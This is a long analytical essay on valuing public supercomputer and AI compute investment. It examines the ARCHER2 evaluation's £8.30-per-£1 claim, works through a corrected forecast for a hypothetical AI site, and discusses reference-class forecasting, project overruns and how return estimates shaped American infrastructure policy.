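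Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can control how they run AI but cannot train models as good as the leaders', because the cost of training such models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend open-weight models, shared regional capacity and negotiated guarantees of access. This supports having a moderate amount of computing capacity that a country can switch to essential services in an emergency, with suitable models already installed and tested. Owning every part of AI would be far more expensive, and their conclusions do not support it.

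If the government plans to use a research machine as its reserve in a crisis, it should also subtract the value of the interrupted research from the reserve's estimated benefit. If it keeps chips idle for emergencies instead, they will become obsolete. A contract that gives the state priority access to privately owned domestic chips might provide the same protection for less money. A government should get a price for such a contract before it uses insurance to justify buying a machine.

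## How a UK supercomputer was credited with £8.30 for every £1

The London Economics evaluation of ARCHER2 is far more careful than the surveys of success stories. The evaluators counted research costs as well as the price of the computer, and tried to exclude work that users could have done elsewhere. A search found no recent estimate for a public computer with more detailed published calculations.

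ARCHER2, at the University of Edinburgh, is a research supercomputer built from general-purpose processors, not AI chips. Scientists use it mainly for simulations. Materials science took 42% of its computing time, fluid dynamics 17% and climate science 10%. It opened fully in November 2021, with closure planned five years later. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds it, commissioned an evaluation, which estimated its benefits up to the planned closure. The evaluation is dated November 2025, and London Economics published it in March 2026.

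Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, gives the full calculation, in 2025 prices.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Spillovers from research | 3,719.5 |
| All other benefits | 546.3 |
| **Total benefits** | **4,265.8** |
| Buying and running the machine | 99.6 |
| Public grants for research that depended on it | 411.9 |
| **Total cost** | **511.5** |

Dividing the benefits by the cost, which includes the grants as well as the machine, gives £8.30 for every £1. Counting only the machine as a cost would have given £43. Spillovers that nobody observed make up 87% of the benefits.

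### Grants times a multiplier

The evaluators calculated the £3.7 billion by multiplying the funding for research on ARCHER2 by an estimate of what publicly funded research is worth on average. They did not trace the figure to particular discoveries, so it would have been the same if the simulations had led to unusually valuable products or to none.

They assumed that each £1 of public research funding raises the output of private companies by 40p a year, starting after six years and lasting for twenty. With future benefits discounted at 3.5% a year, the multiplier is

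0.40 × [(1 − 1.035^−20) ÷ 0.035] ÷ 1.035^6 ≈ 4.6

The part in square brackets is the value of £1 a year for twenty years, and dividing by 1.035^6 allows for the six-year wait. The low case, a gain of 20p a year for ten years, gives a multiplier of 1.4. The multiplier depends as much on how long the gain lasts as on its size.

| Annual gain per £1 | How long it lasts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20p | 10 years | 1.4 |
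| 20p | 20 years | 2.3 |
| 40p | 10 years | 2.7 |
| 40p | 20 years | 4.6 |
| 40p | Forever | 9.3 |

The published figures do not fit this method. Multiplying the £411.9 million of grants by 4.6 gives £1.9 billion, about half of the £3.7 billion that the evaluators reported. Reaching £3.7 billion would require about £810 million of grants or a multiplier of 9.

Part of the gap could come from research money provided by charities and companies, which the evaluators counted when estimating spillovers but not as a public cost, although it came to only £51 million by 2025. The evaluators had also reduced the grants to 65% of the total, to leave out research that did not depend on ARCHER2. If they did not make the same reduction when calculating spillovers, the grants would come to £634 million and the spillovers to £2.9 billion. Both explanations together would account for about £3.2 billion of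 spillovers.

The same gap appears in a second scenario, in which the government kept the previous machine, ARCHER1, so a slip in a single figure is unlikely. In that scenario, £160.8 million of grants produced £1,243 million of spillovers, a ratio of 7.7. The evaluators lowered the multiplier by 17% because research on an older machine would be of lower quality. Without that reduction the ratio would be 9.3, which is also the multiplier for a gain that lasts forever. Their model may have continued the gains beyond twenty years, but the published workings do not show whether it did.

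With the multiplier the evaluators describe, total benefits would be about £2.4 billion. The return would be about £4.80 for every £1, or close to £5 with the charity and company money included.

### Where the 40% comes from

The 40% comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the UK's science ministry (DSIT). DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) explains that, after six years, an average £100 million of public research and development (R&D) raises private sector productivity by £40 million a year.

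Frontier used a method that the economist Jonathan Haskel and two co-authors had developed in 2014. Haskel's team compared seven British industries between 1995 and 2007. If public research makes companies more productive, industries in which many firms work with universities should gain most from it. Like Fernald's comparison of industries with many and few trucks, this design rules out general prosperity as the explanation. However, firms may start working with universities because they already expect to grow. Haskel's team estimated an annual return of 20%. Frontier applied the method to more detailed data and got 40%, so changing only the data doubled the multiplier.

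In a 2010 study with Gavin Wallis, Haskel had found a much higher return. They compared productivity growth across the British market sector with what the research councils (the public bodies that fund much of Britain's university research) had spent in earlier years. Their data on government spending covered only the twenty financial years to 2005–06. They estimated that £1 of research council spending led to £12.70 of extra output in British companies. London Economics used this figure in 2019, when it evaluated several British supercomputers together and reported returns of £6.50 to £19.50 for every £1.

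Herr reports the main objection to the £12.70 figure, which is that the regressions test only for correlation, so rising productivity might have led the government to spend more on research. Haskel and Wallis got similar results when they used spending from one, two or three years earlier, and thought it unlikely that ministers had foreseen productivity growth so far ahead. As with roads, using earlier years' figures is only partly reassuring. With twenty years of data, it is also hard to separate the effect of research from other gradual changes, such as the spread of computers. Two later studies used much the same approach and found £10.71 for Britain and £9.70 for Australia, but they would share any bias in the method.

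The change from 12.7 to 4.6 was therefore an improvement. It also follows the pattern of estimates for roads and other public capital, the largest of which came from a single country's history.

American evidence suggests that 40% could be too low. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied changes in the research budgets that Congress approved, concentrating on those that were not a response to the state of the economy. This guards against reverse causality better than using earlier years' spending does. DSIT gives their estimate of the return on American government R&D as 140% to 210%. In the evaluators' formula, that would give a multiplier of 16 to 24.

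The ministry prefers British evidence because returns seem to differ widely between countries. A large economy probably also keeps more of the benefit of its own research, while many of the companies that use a British discovery are abroad. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculated their return from an elasticity, and because the stock of research is small compared with the economy, a small error in the elasticity becomes a large error in the return, as it does with state compute.

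Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated the return on innovation without regressions. In their basic calculation, American output per person grows by 1.8% a year because the country spends 2.7% of GDP on innovation. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of 1.8% of GDP is worth 36% of GDP, which is 13.3 times the spending. Other assumptions gave ratios from 5 to more than 20. The calculation makes it plausible that innovation as a whole has a very high return, but it credits innovation spending with all the growth. It also gives an average return for private and public spending together and cannot show what one more grant would achieve.

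All these figures are averages over thousands of projects, a few of which probably account for much of the benefit. DSIT estimates that £1 of public R&D produces £8 of net benefits on average, but it does not apply that figure to individual programmes, especially in business cases. The ARCHER2 evaluators built their own multiplier, but still applied a national average to the users of one machine. Both estimates rely on Frontier's 40%, so the closeness of £8 and £8.30 is not independent confirmation.

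### What the grants would have paid for instead

To estimate additionality, the evaluators asked users how much of their research would be impossible without ARCHER2. The median answer was 65%, so they credited the machine with the spillovers from that share. They assumed that another 10% would have moved to commercial cloud computing, and counted only the money saved. They counted no research benefit for the remaining 25%, which could have run on other public machines. This may have understated ARCHER2's benefit, since those machines might not have had room.

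The 65% is still weak evidence. About 200 people answered the survey, while some 5,750 accounts had run jobs on the machine. Users get their computing time free and would benefit from the machine's replacement. Answers to another question in the same survey implied that 90% of the work was impossible without a national machine, so the result depended heavily on the wording. The evaluators chose the lower figure and tested a range from 40% to 90%. The 65% could also be too low, because the median gives a small project the same weight as a large one, and the largest simulations are the hardest to move elsewhere.

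Even if the 65% is exactly right, a materials scientist who could not run a simulation would still have a salary, a laboratory and other ideas, and the research council would still have its budget. About two in five users strongly agreed that without ARCHER2 they would do different work. Herr accepts in footnote 69 that the grants would probably have gone to other research, which would also have led to publications. For this reason the evaluators left the ordinary value of publications out of a second, narrower ratio. But in the headline figure they compared the spillovers from research on ARCHER2 with no research at all.

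If the grant money would otherwise have funded other research, the relevant benefit of ARCHER2 is the extra value of the research done on it over the research it replaced. The grants are then not a cost of having the machine, and most of the spillovers are not a benefit of it. The table assumes that the other research would have had the average multiplier of 4.6.

| Research on ARCHER2, compared with what it replaced | Extra spillovers | Per £1 spent on the machine |
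|---|---|---|
| 10% less valuable | −£190m | −£1.90 |
| Equally valuable | £0 | £0 |
| 10% more valuable | £190m | £1.90 |
| 50% more valuable | £950m | £9.50 |

The machine cost so little compared with the grants that even a small improvement in research would pay for it. This is a good argument for research computing in general, but nobody has measured the improvement, and a survey about which projects are impossible cannot measure it. The evaluators did compare papers that used ARCHER2 with similar papers, and valued the additional citations at £0.4 million. That figure doesn't show what the research was worth to the economy, because they valued each citation at about £10, for the half-hour someone spends reading the paper.

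Two in five users also strongly agreed that they would move abroad if Britain had no such machine. If they did, the country would lose more than the difference between two projects. But far fewer people usually move than say they will, and the grants of those who left could go to researchers who stayed.

The same problem affects the evaluators' claim that replacing ARCHER1 with ARCHER2 returned £9.50 for every additional £1. Of the £294 million in extra costs, £251 million is grants. The comparison therefore assumes that Britain would have spent £251 million less on research if it had kept the old computer.

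### Taking apart the £5.20

The narrower ratio leaves out the research spillovers and the grants. Dividing the other £517 million of benefits by the machine's £99.6 million cost gives £5.20 for every £1. This is a better measure of what the computer itself contributed, but most of it also depends on assumptions.

| Benefit | £ million | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing for researchers | 188.9 | Commercial cloud prices |
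| Higher pay for people trained on ARCHER2 | 153.8 | Users' opinions of pay in industry |
| Gains to companies that used it | 75.5 | Assumed rise in profits |
| Spin-out companies and patents | 71.5 | Assumed numbers and average values |
| Training, software, outreach, helpdesk and extra citations | 27.2 | Mostly course prices and people's time |

The first benefit covers only the tenth of the research that might have moved to the cloud. The evaluators averaged several providers' list prices and got 6.5p for an hour on one processor core, about forty times what ARCHER2 notionally charges its main users. At that price, a tenth of the machine's work would have cost £189 million, nearly twice the cost of the whole machine. If grants were spread evenly, that research had about £62 million of public money, so its cloud bills would have been three times its grants. Researchers would surely have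 run fewer simulations, and the ones they gave up would have been worth less to them than the cloud price. Using the cheapest provider's price, 2.8p, would lower the benefit to about £79 million. The tenth also includes users who were undecided about the cloud, and counting only those who thought they were likely to use it would halve the benefit.

The pay estimate starts from a survey question about how much more graduates with supercomputing skills earn in industry. The 70 people who answered gave an average of 26.8%. Many of them were supervisors or young researchers with reason to be optimistic, so the evaluators reduced the figure to 18.8%, or £9,235 a year. They applied this increase over a 34-year working life to about 705 people they expected to take jobs in British industry. Including the tax that employers pay, each person adds about £218,000.

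A premium of that size is believable, since Herr cites studies that found premiums of 14% and 23% for AI skills. But people who choose computational research may have been better at mathematics to begin with, and many could have learned the same skills on a smaller machine. The skills may also become outdated. If the premium lasted ten years, the benefit would be about £65 million.

The estimate for companies seems to contain an error. The evaluators assumed that 38% of companies using the machine would earn 1% more profit. A company whose profit rises by 1% while its profit margin stays the same has 1% more sales, so the average increase in sales across all the companies would be 0.38%. The evaluators also divided by the typical profit margin of 9%, and got 4.2%. That step would be correct only if the extra profit were 1% of sales, but they had described it as 1% of profit. Without the division,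 the benefit falls from £75.5 million to about £7 million.

For spin-outs, the evaluators assumed nine companies, each worth £15.3 million to the economy over its lifetime, and credited ARCHER2 with about half of that value. Of the five they name, three date from 2020 or earlier, before the full machine opened, and four had a combined net worth of about £6 million. Net worth doesn't measure lifetime contribution, and one very successful company could justify the whole estimate. But here too, the grants would otherwise have funded other research, which might have produced its own companies.

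Correcting the apparent error lowers the ratio from £5.20 to about £4.50, and also using the cheapest cloud price lowers it to about £3.40. The costs are also uncertain, because the evaluators took them from the machine's business case, and actual spending can differ from planned spending. The computer could still easily have been a good investment, since its users valued it highly and it cost less than £20 million a year.

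### How 30:1 widened the range

The evaluators report that the true return is plausibly between £4.60 and £24.10 for every £1. To get this range, they ran their model 10,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions and left out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The median was £12.90. They called their central estimate of £8.30 conservative because about three-quarters of the results were above it.

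The high results come largely from how the analysis drew the research multiplier. It used a bell curve centred on 4.6 and removed everything below 1.4. It set the curve's width by placing the 30:1 return that IDC had reported for European academic computing four standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation is (30 − 4.6) ÷ 4, or 6.35.

Herr warns that IDC studied only seven academic projects, all of them successes. Placing 30 at four standard deviations makes other high multipliers more likely, although, as Herr explains, the model would almost never draw one as high as 30. The resulting curve puts 5% of multipliers above 16. If the evaluators had placed Haskel and Wallis's 12.7 at four standard deviations instead, only 5% would be above 8.

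The curve is also lopsided. The lower limit of 1.4 is only half a standard deviation below the centre, so the model discards many low values and keeps nearly all the high ones. The multipliers it draws average about 7.8, and about 72% of them are above 4.6. The central estimate looks cautious because of the shape the evaluators chose, not because they had evidence that returns are usually higher.

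The range also doesn't cover every possible error. All 10,000 runs compare the research with no research, so none tests what would have happened if the grants had gone elsewhere.

### Lower returns at other facilities

The evaluators also published a comparison with other research facilities, most of which reported lower returns.

| Facility | Reported return per £1, €1 or $1 |
|---|---|
| Hartree Centre, UK (early results) | 0.92 |
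| Upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider | 1.7 |
| Diamond, UK X-ray facility | About 1.85 |
| HPC Wales | 2.1 to 8.4 |
| US neutron research facilities | 2.4 to 4.6 |
| UK fusion research | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| CSC, Finland's supercomputing centre | 25 to 37 |

Comparing these figures mainly shows how much the choice of method matters, not that ARCHER2 was a better investment than the collider. The studies counted different benefits, and the Hartree Centre was studied before most of its benefits could appear. The Finnish figures come from a press release that did not explain them. If the analysts for Diamond had multiplied all its research funding by 4.6, they would probably have reported a much higher return too.

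### If the machine ran AI

An AI machine would change several parts of this calculation. The saving per hour over cloud prices would be much smaller. ARCHER2's notional charge was a fortieth of the cloud price, but on the earlier figures for Nvidia's B200, public chips in use 70% of the time cost about half as much per hour as rented ones, excluding electricity and staff.

Companies already rent AI chips in large numbers, so a larger share of AI projects than of ARCHER2 projects would probably go ahead without a public machine, except where researchers cannot rent enough chips. Many of the simulations on ARCHER2 need thousands of processors that exchange data constantly, and fewer than 15% of its users thought they would be likely to use the cloud instead.

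The benefits of AI research might start and end sooner. If it raised output by 40p a year for each £1 spent, starting after two years instead of six and lasting only five, the multiplier would be 1.7. The multiplier could be far higher if AI research is worth more than average research, but no estimate based on British industries before 2008 can show whether it is.

The method is also unreliable for large machines. Because it calculates spillovers from grants, a more expensive computer lowers the return unless it attracts more grants. With £412 million of grants and a multiplier of 4.6, a £100 million machine gives £3.70 of spillovers for every £1 of total cost, and a £500 million machine gives £2.10. The larger one might allow much better research, but the formula would not count that benefit. An evaluator could instead assume that grants will grow with the machine, but then the formula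 would make almost any expansion look worthwhile.

The AI Research Resource has had its own evaluation. London Economics won a £265,224 contract to carry it out from February 2025 to March 2026, according to the government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2025). The firm was asked to assess whether the programme had led to more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI, and what had gone well or badly in delivering it. Thirteen months is long enough to count projects and survey users, but too short to observe productivity effects that take six years to appear.

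The only results known so far come from Salmon's account. A search found no published breakdown of the government's estimate of £6 for every £1 into research spillovers, savings on cloud computing and other benefits. It also found nothing showing whether the costs in that estimate include research grants. If the estimate also relies on Frontier's 40% figure, it does not independently support the return on ARCHER2.

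## A forecast corrected step by step

An invented forecast shows how much each of these faults can change a headline number. A government plans to spend £1 billion on an AI site, two-thirds on computing equipment and the rest on the building and power supply. The promoter expects benefits of £500 million a year for five years, after electricity and staff costs, and announces a return of £2.50 for every £1.

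### From £2.50 to 91p

The promoter has not discounted the benefits. Discounting them at 3.5% a year, the rate the ARCHER2 evaluators used, reduces them from £2,500 million to £2,258 million. If only 65% of that is additional, the share ARCHER2's users suggested, the benefits fall to £1,467 million.

The next correction helps the promoter, because the building and grid connection will still be useful after five years. If they lose 3% of their value a year, they will be worth £286 million by then, or £241 million after discounting. The marginal cost of public funds is usually £1.30 for each £1 raised, but it falls to about £1.20 here because the extra output brings in some tax.

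Finally, the site may open late. If the government has already bought the chips and will retire them five years after purchase, when newer ones do the same work far more cheaply, a one-year delay leaves four years of benefits and a two-year delay leaves three.

| Correction | Benefits | Cost | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter's claim | £2,500m | £1,000m | £2.50 |
| Discount at 3.5% | £2,258m | £1,000m | £2.26 |
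| Count only the additional 65% | £1,467m | £1,000m | £1.47 |
| Add the remaining value of the site | £1,708m | £1,000m | £1.71 |
| Apply a marginal cost of public funds of 1.2 | £1,708m | £1,200m | £1.42 |
| Open one year late | £1,394m | £1,200m | £1.16 |
| Open two years late instead | £1,091m | £1,200m | £0.91 |

The whole calculation fits in one formula:

return = (q × B × F + V) ÷ (m × C)

where q is additionality, B the promoter's annual benefits, V the discounted remaining value of the site, m the marginal cost of public funds and C the amount spent. F converts a yearly benefit into a discounted total. With a discount rate of r and a delay of d years,

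F = [(1 + r)^−d − (1 + r)^−5] ÷ r

which is 4.52 if the site opens on time, 3.55 if it is a year late and 2.62 if it is two years late.

The order of the corrections affects how large each one looks but not the final answer. The cost of taxation takes 29p off £1.71 here, but would have taken 42p off the promoter's £2.50 if it had been applied first.

If the government had waited to pay for the chips until the site was ready, a one-year delay would have reduced the return only from £1.42 to about £1.40.

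### What would bring back £2.50

The promoter could fairly object that the forecast leaves out research spillovers if the £500 million a year covers only gains to the machine's users. To return £2.50 per pound of cost after a two-year delay, the project needs benefits of 2.5 × £1,200 million, or £3,000 million. The forecast benefits come to £1,091 million, so discounted spillovers would have to supply about £1,900 million, roughly 1.75 times the users' gains.

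The ARCHER2 evaluators assumed that £1 of public research produces spillovers worth about £4.60. If the researchers would have had their grants anyway, the machine's benefit is only the value it adds to their work. The machine would have to make £830 million worth of research 50% more valuable, or £4,150 million worth 10% more valuable, in the three years before the chips are retired.

The first of these is conceivable in a country with a large research budget. UK Research and Innovation alone is due to spend about £9.7 billion a year, so £830 million would be about 3% of three years' spending. The machine would have to serve many strong groups that could not rent enough chips, in fields where a lack of computing limits discoveries. A 50% improvement is a lot to expect, though, and nobody has measured one. If most users could have rented chips, or the machine mainly runs routine work, £1,900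 million is not plausible.

Research spillovers can bring the delayed project to break-even far more easily than they can lift it to the promoter's figure. The project is £109 million short of breaking even, a gap it could close by making about £240 million worth of research 10% more valuable.

A promoter could also reach £2.50 by adding about £1,200 million of new research grants to the plan and counting their spillovers. On these assumptions, a grant returns £3.80 for every £1 that it costs society, whatever happens to the computer. Adding the grants would therefore raise the project's average return without making the computer a better investment.

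### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the site that opens one year late and returns £1.16, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range, worst to best | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | 40% to 90% | £0.79 to £1.53 |
| Age at which the chips retire | 3 to 6 years | £0.73 to £1.37 |
| Opening date | Two years late to on time | £0.91 to £1.42 |
| Final cost | 73% over budget to on budget | £0.67 to £1.16 |
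| Discount rate | 10% to 1% | £0.93 to £1.27 |
| Marginal cost of public funds | 1.5 to 1.1 | £0.93 to £1.27 |
| Annual benefits | 34% below forecast to as forecast | £0.84 to £1.16 |
| Remaining value | Nothing to site plus used chips | £0.96 to £1.27 |

Varying additionality from 40% to 90%, the range the ARCHER2 evaluators tested, changes the result most. An AI machine could easily fall in the lower half of that range if many of its users could rent chips instead. A machine that opens on time breaks even if 42% of its benefits are additional. The break-even share rises to 54% if it opens a year late and 73% if it opens two years late.

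These rankings depend on how wide the ranges are as well as on the formula. A 10% increase in cost lowers the return by 9%, while a 10% fall in additionality lowers it by 8%. Additionality still ranks higher because a ministry can get a firm price for chips but may not know within a factor of two how much of their use is new.

The range for retirement is three to six years because operators replace chips that often. The calculation also assumes that the machine is as useful in its last year as in its first. If its benefits fell by 10% a year as newer machines overtook it, the return would be 95p.

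The discount rate matters less than it would for a road. Its range, based on Välilä (2024), *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, runs from the lowest rates used in rich countries to a high rate for a developing country. The range for remaining value runs from a site with no buyer to one whose five-year-old chips sell for 24% of their original price.

Changing one assumption at a time doesn't show the combined effect when several are wrong. With 40% additionality and a two-year delay, the return is 64p. With 90% additionality and an on-time opening, it is £1.89, still well below the promoter's claim.

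### Starting from the record

A forecaster can build such ranges from the details of the project, as above, or from the results of similar projects, an approach called reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined this second approach in 1979, after finding that planners who concentrate on their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, turned it into a practical method. He reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

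The forecaster first chooses a class of similar completed projects and divides each one's actual cost by its estimated cost. The forecaster then uses the spread of these ratios to decide how much to add to the new project's estimate. If four-fifths of the similar projects cost no more than 30% above their estimates, a budget 30% above the new estimate has roughly an 80% chance of being enough. The forecaster can then adjust for real differences between the project and its class. The same steps work for opening dates and benefits.

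*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) gives the best-known ratios of actual to forecast costs and benefits, covering 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Benefits, usually measured as the number of users in the first year, were below forecast on average.

| Type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefits ÷ estimate |
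|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasters typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by 50% to 200%. For roads, by far the largest of these four groups, the averages imply an overstatement of only about 29% (1.24 divided by 0.96).

If the invented AI site, already a year late, also had the average road project's cost and benefit errors, its return would fall from £1.16 to 91p. With the average rail project's errors, it would fall to 60p. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and neither of these fits well. Rail forecasts fail largely because fewer passengers come than predicted, while a free research computer rarely lacks applicants.

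Information technology (IT) projects, which may seem closer to AI compute, have cost overruns that average 73%, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles on the method. But the average is a poor guide to these projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the overruns follow a power law, in which the chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^−α. If α is 1, doubling x only halves that chance, so rare, very large overruns make up most of the total.

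*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) later compared 23 project types and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. With such an α, the fitted curve has no finite average, and the average in the data tends to keep rising as researchers add more projects. Real overruns have a limit because governments eventually cancel projects, but 73% is still better treated as a warning than as a standard amount to add.

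A cluster of standard AI chips is probably less risky than most IT projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that one-off designs cause much of the extreme risk and that repeated modules reduce it. Chips come in identical racks at a known price, so overruns are more likely on the building, the power supply and any custom software. A 73% overrun on the invented site's building and power supply alone would raise the total cost by 24%.

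The method has mostly done well in tests. Cantarelli and colleagues describe studies of Turkish public buildings and British roads, among others, in which it improved cost forecasts or helped limit overruns. But they cite a 2022 study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, in which reference-class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money and others that were worth building, with no overall improvement. A forecaster also has to choose between a broad class, in which projects differ greatly, and a narrow one with too few projects to be reliable.

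### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects. They argued that the sample was unrepresentative and accused his team of choosing data selectively. They also objected to measuring overruns from the budget at the time a government decides to build. They preferred to measure from the later budget, at the time the government signs contracts, which usually gives a smaller overrun.

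In their reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, as they had said from the start. They thought it understated overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of badly run ones have reason to hide theirs. They denied selecting data and pointed out that a smaller share of their projects had overrun (86%) than in one of Love's own studies (95% of 58 Australian projects).

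Flyvbjerg's team has the better argument about when to start measuring. A ministry deciding whether to buy a supercomputer needs to know how reliable the estimate it has is, and measuring from a contract signed two years later does not show that. The argument about the sample is harder to settle because outsiders cannot access the database. Many of the organisations that supplied figures insisted on confidentiality.

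The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism bias (the tendency to expect things to go better than experience justifies) and deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. Love and others give more weight to complexity and honest error. Honest error alone should produce underruns about as often as overruns, but neither side has found that.

Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge a third possibility. Suppose three proposed AI sites would each return £1.50 for every £1 spent, and honest forecasters estimate £1, £1.50 and £2. The ministry picks the site with the highest estimate and gets £1.50 instead of £2, although no forecaster was biased. The more proposals a government receives, the more it should expect the winning forecast to be too high.

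The database shows how far projects missed their forecasts. Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, makes a different objection, that a project can miss its forecast and still be worth building. He simulated projects with an average overrun of 43% and 17% fewer users than expected, and 87.5% of them had benefits greater than their costs. That share depends on his assumptions, including a 25-year life and expected first-year benefits worth 10% to 50% of the construction cost.

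His point is sound, but it is less reassuring for buyers of chips. At a discount rate of 4%, an asset expected to produce annual benefits worth half its cost for 25 years would still return £4.50 for every £1 spent after such errors. An asset that lasted five years would return £1.30, before any correction for additionality or taxes.

### How public supercomputers have done

ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed much more testing than expected, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026). It would have been the 13th fastest computer in the world if it had opened on time in May 2020, but it was 22nd when it opened and 88th by the time of the audit. In the invented forecast, an 18-month delay would give a return of about £1.04.

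The auditors also found that the government had been too slow to replace ARCHER2. They expected a gap of at least 13 months between its closure in November 2026 and the start of its successor in Edinburgh. A forecast for one machine would not include the computing that researchers lose during such a gap.

Aurora, an American supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, had a longer delay. insideHPC's *Exascale Exasperation* (2020) recounts that it was planned as a smaller machine, due in 2018, until Intel cancelled the processor and network technology it depended on. Intel then had trouble making the new chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback* reports that an American energy official called some delay "not unexpected" when the government signs contracts four to five years ahead, and said that budgets allow for it. The laboratory officially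 opened Aurora in 2025, seven years after the original due date. That gap overstates the delay to any one project, because the finished machine was far more powerful than the original design.

Some projects do keep to their schedules. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that four of the seven major projects the National Science Foundation had under construction in July 2025 had slipped by 4 to 27 months. But the foundation's $457.4 million Leadership-Class Computing Facility was still due in March 2028.

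Three machines are far too few for a reference class, and auditors and journalists are more likely to write about projects that go wrong. A search found no public dataset that compares the planned and actual costs, opening dates and use of government supercomputers. Until one exists, the zero-to-two-year range for delays is a reasonable guess based on a handful of cases.

### What a ministry should publish

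Governments could build that dataset at little cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 of their 2,062 projects. In Britain, the National Audit Office found that UK Research and Innovation had no central register of how its research facilities perform and no standard measures for them to report. The agency told the auditors that its research councils held this information separately.

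A ministry should publish its forecast, with the working spreadsheet, before it approves a machine, and should not revise that version. It can add the actual figures alongside it each year.

| Line of the calculation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Amount spent (C) | Estimate and contingency at approval, split between chips, site and software; final cost of each |
| Annual benefits (B) | Source and sum for each benefit; running costs; chip hours awarded and actually used |
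| Additionality (q) | Scores of accepted and rejected applicants; what each group later published, sold and spent on other computing |
| Discounting (r) | Discount rate, price year and the year in which each cost and benefit falls |
| Delay (d) | Planned and actual dates for paying for the chips, receiving them, first use and full service |
| Useful life | Planned and actual retirement dates; share of hours lost to faults |
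| Remaining value (V) | Yearly valuation of the site; resale prices of retired chips; terms of the grid connection |
| Cost of public funds (m) | The figure used, the tax or budget that pays, and any extra tax revenue assumed |
| Research spillovers | Grants to users; spillovers assumed per £1; what the grants would otherwise have funded |

Applicants' names and some commercial prices may have to stay confidential. The ministry can give independent researchers secure access to the individual records and publish totals for everyone else.

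Someone with no stake in the purchase should check the forecast. GAO found that when the American nuclear weapons agency bought its El Capitan supercomputer, the contractor managing the purchase also carried out the analysis of alternatives, which violated the agency's own policy. The checker should see the options the ministry rejected, including renting, because the forecast for the chosen machine cannot show whether the same money would have bought more computing elsewhere.

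## How return claims shape spending decisions

An independent check on a forecast is useful only if the people who approve the spending are willing to change their minds. High return estimates influence governments, but usually in combination with a recession, a lobby or an expiring law. A shortage of money can stop a project even when its estimated returns are high. The American infrastructure debate is the best-documented example.

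### From a regression to a presidential campaign

Aschauer took his findings to a political audience in *Public Investment and Private Sector Growth* (1990), which called the shortage of public investment America's "third deficit". The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank backed by trade unions, published it. According to Reason (1992), a libertarian magazine, Robert Reich had helped found the institute and was advising Bill Clinton, an old friend, on economics. In *Is an Infrastructure Crisis Lowering the Nation's Productivity?*, Tatom (1993) called a 1991 piece by Reich a useful summary of the case for spending more on infrastructure.

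Shortly before the Democrats nominated him in 1992, Clinton promised public investment of $50 billion a year in education, health and infrastructure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Pledges May Indeed Be the Ticket for Prosperity*. His campaign's economic plan included a "Rebuild America Fund" of $20 billion a year for four years. Reich (1992) described higher public investment as the plan's centrepiece.

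Economists in the infrastructure debate noticed politicians using their work, which is good evidence that the estimates helped people argue for more spending. Munnell (1992), in *Infrastructure Investment and Economic Growth*, wrote that advocates of spending had "seized on" the findings, while many economists doubted them. Tatom (1993), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, considered the belief in an infrastructure crisis central to Clinton's economic programme.

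It is much weaker evidence that Clinton would have promised less without them. Reason reported that the campaign used the institute's figures on labour markets and education, but its report did not mention infrastructure. A hundred economists, six of them Nobel laureates, had already recommended the same $50 billion. Unemployment was 7.5%, and Ross Perot, an independent candidate, was also promising to rebuild American industry. The Federal Highway Administration's *Transportation Investment* likewise attributes the interest in Aschauer's research partly to the recession at the time.

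The promised spending mostly did not happen. Clinton announced a Rebuild America programme in February 1993, and Tatom put the planned infrastructure spending at about $100 billion over five years. But Reich, who had led Clinton's economic transition team, later recalled in The American Prospect that Clinton put public investment on hold because the budget deficit was much larger than expected. A 1990 budget law also required Congress to offset any increase in such spending with cuts to other programmes, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explained in a study of federal investment. This rule applied even to projects with high expected returns.

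### A highway law with older roots

In December 1991, two years after Aschauer's paper, President George H. W. Bush signed a law authorising $149 billion for highways and public transport over six years. *Creating A Landmark* (Weingroff, 2001) traces the planning back to 1984, five years before the paper, when state highway officials set up a task force on what should follow the interstate system. The federal highway agency began its own review in early 1987. The interstate system was nearly complete and the existing funding law was due to expire in 1991, so Congress would have needed a new law even without Aschauer's paper.

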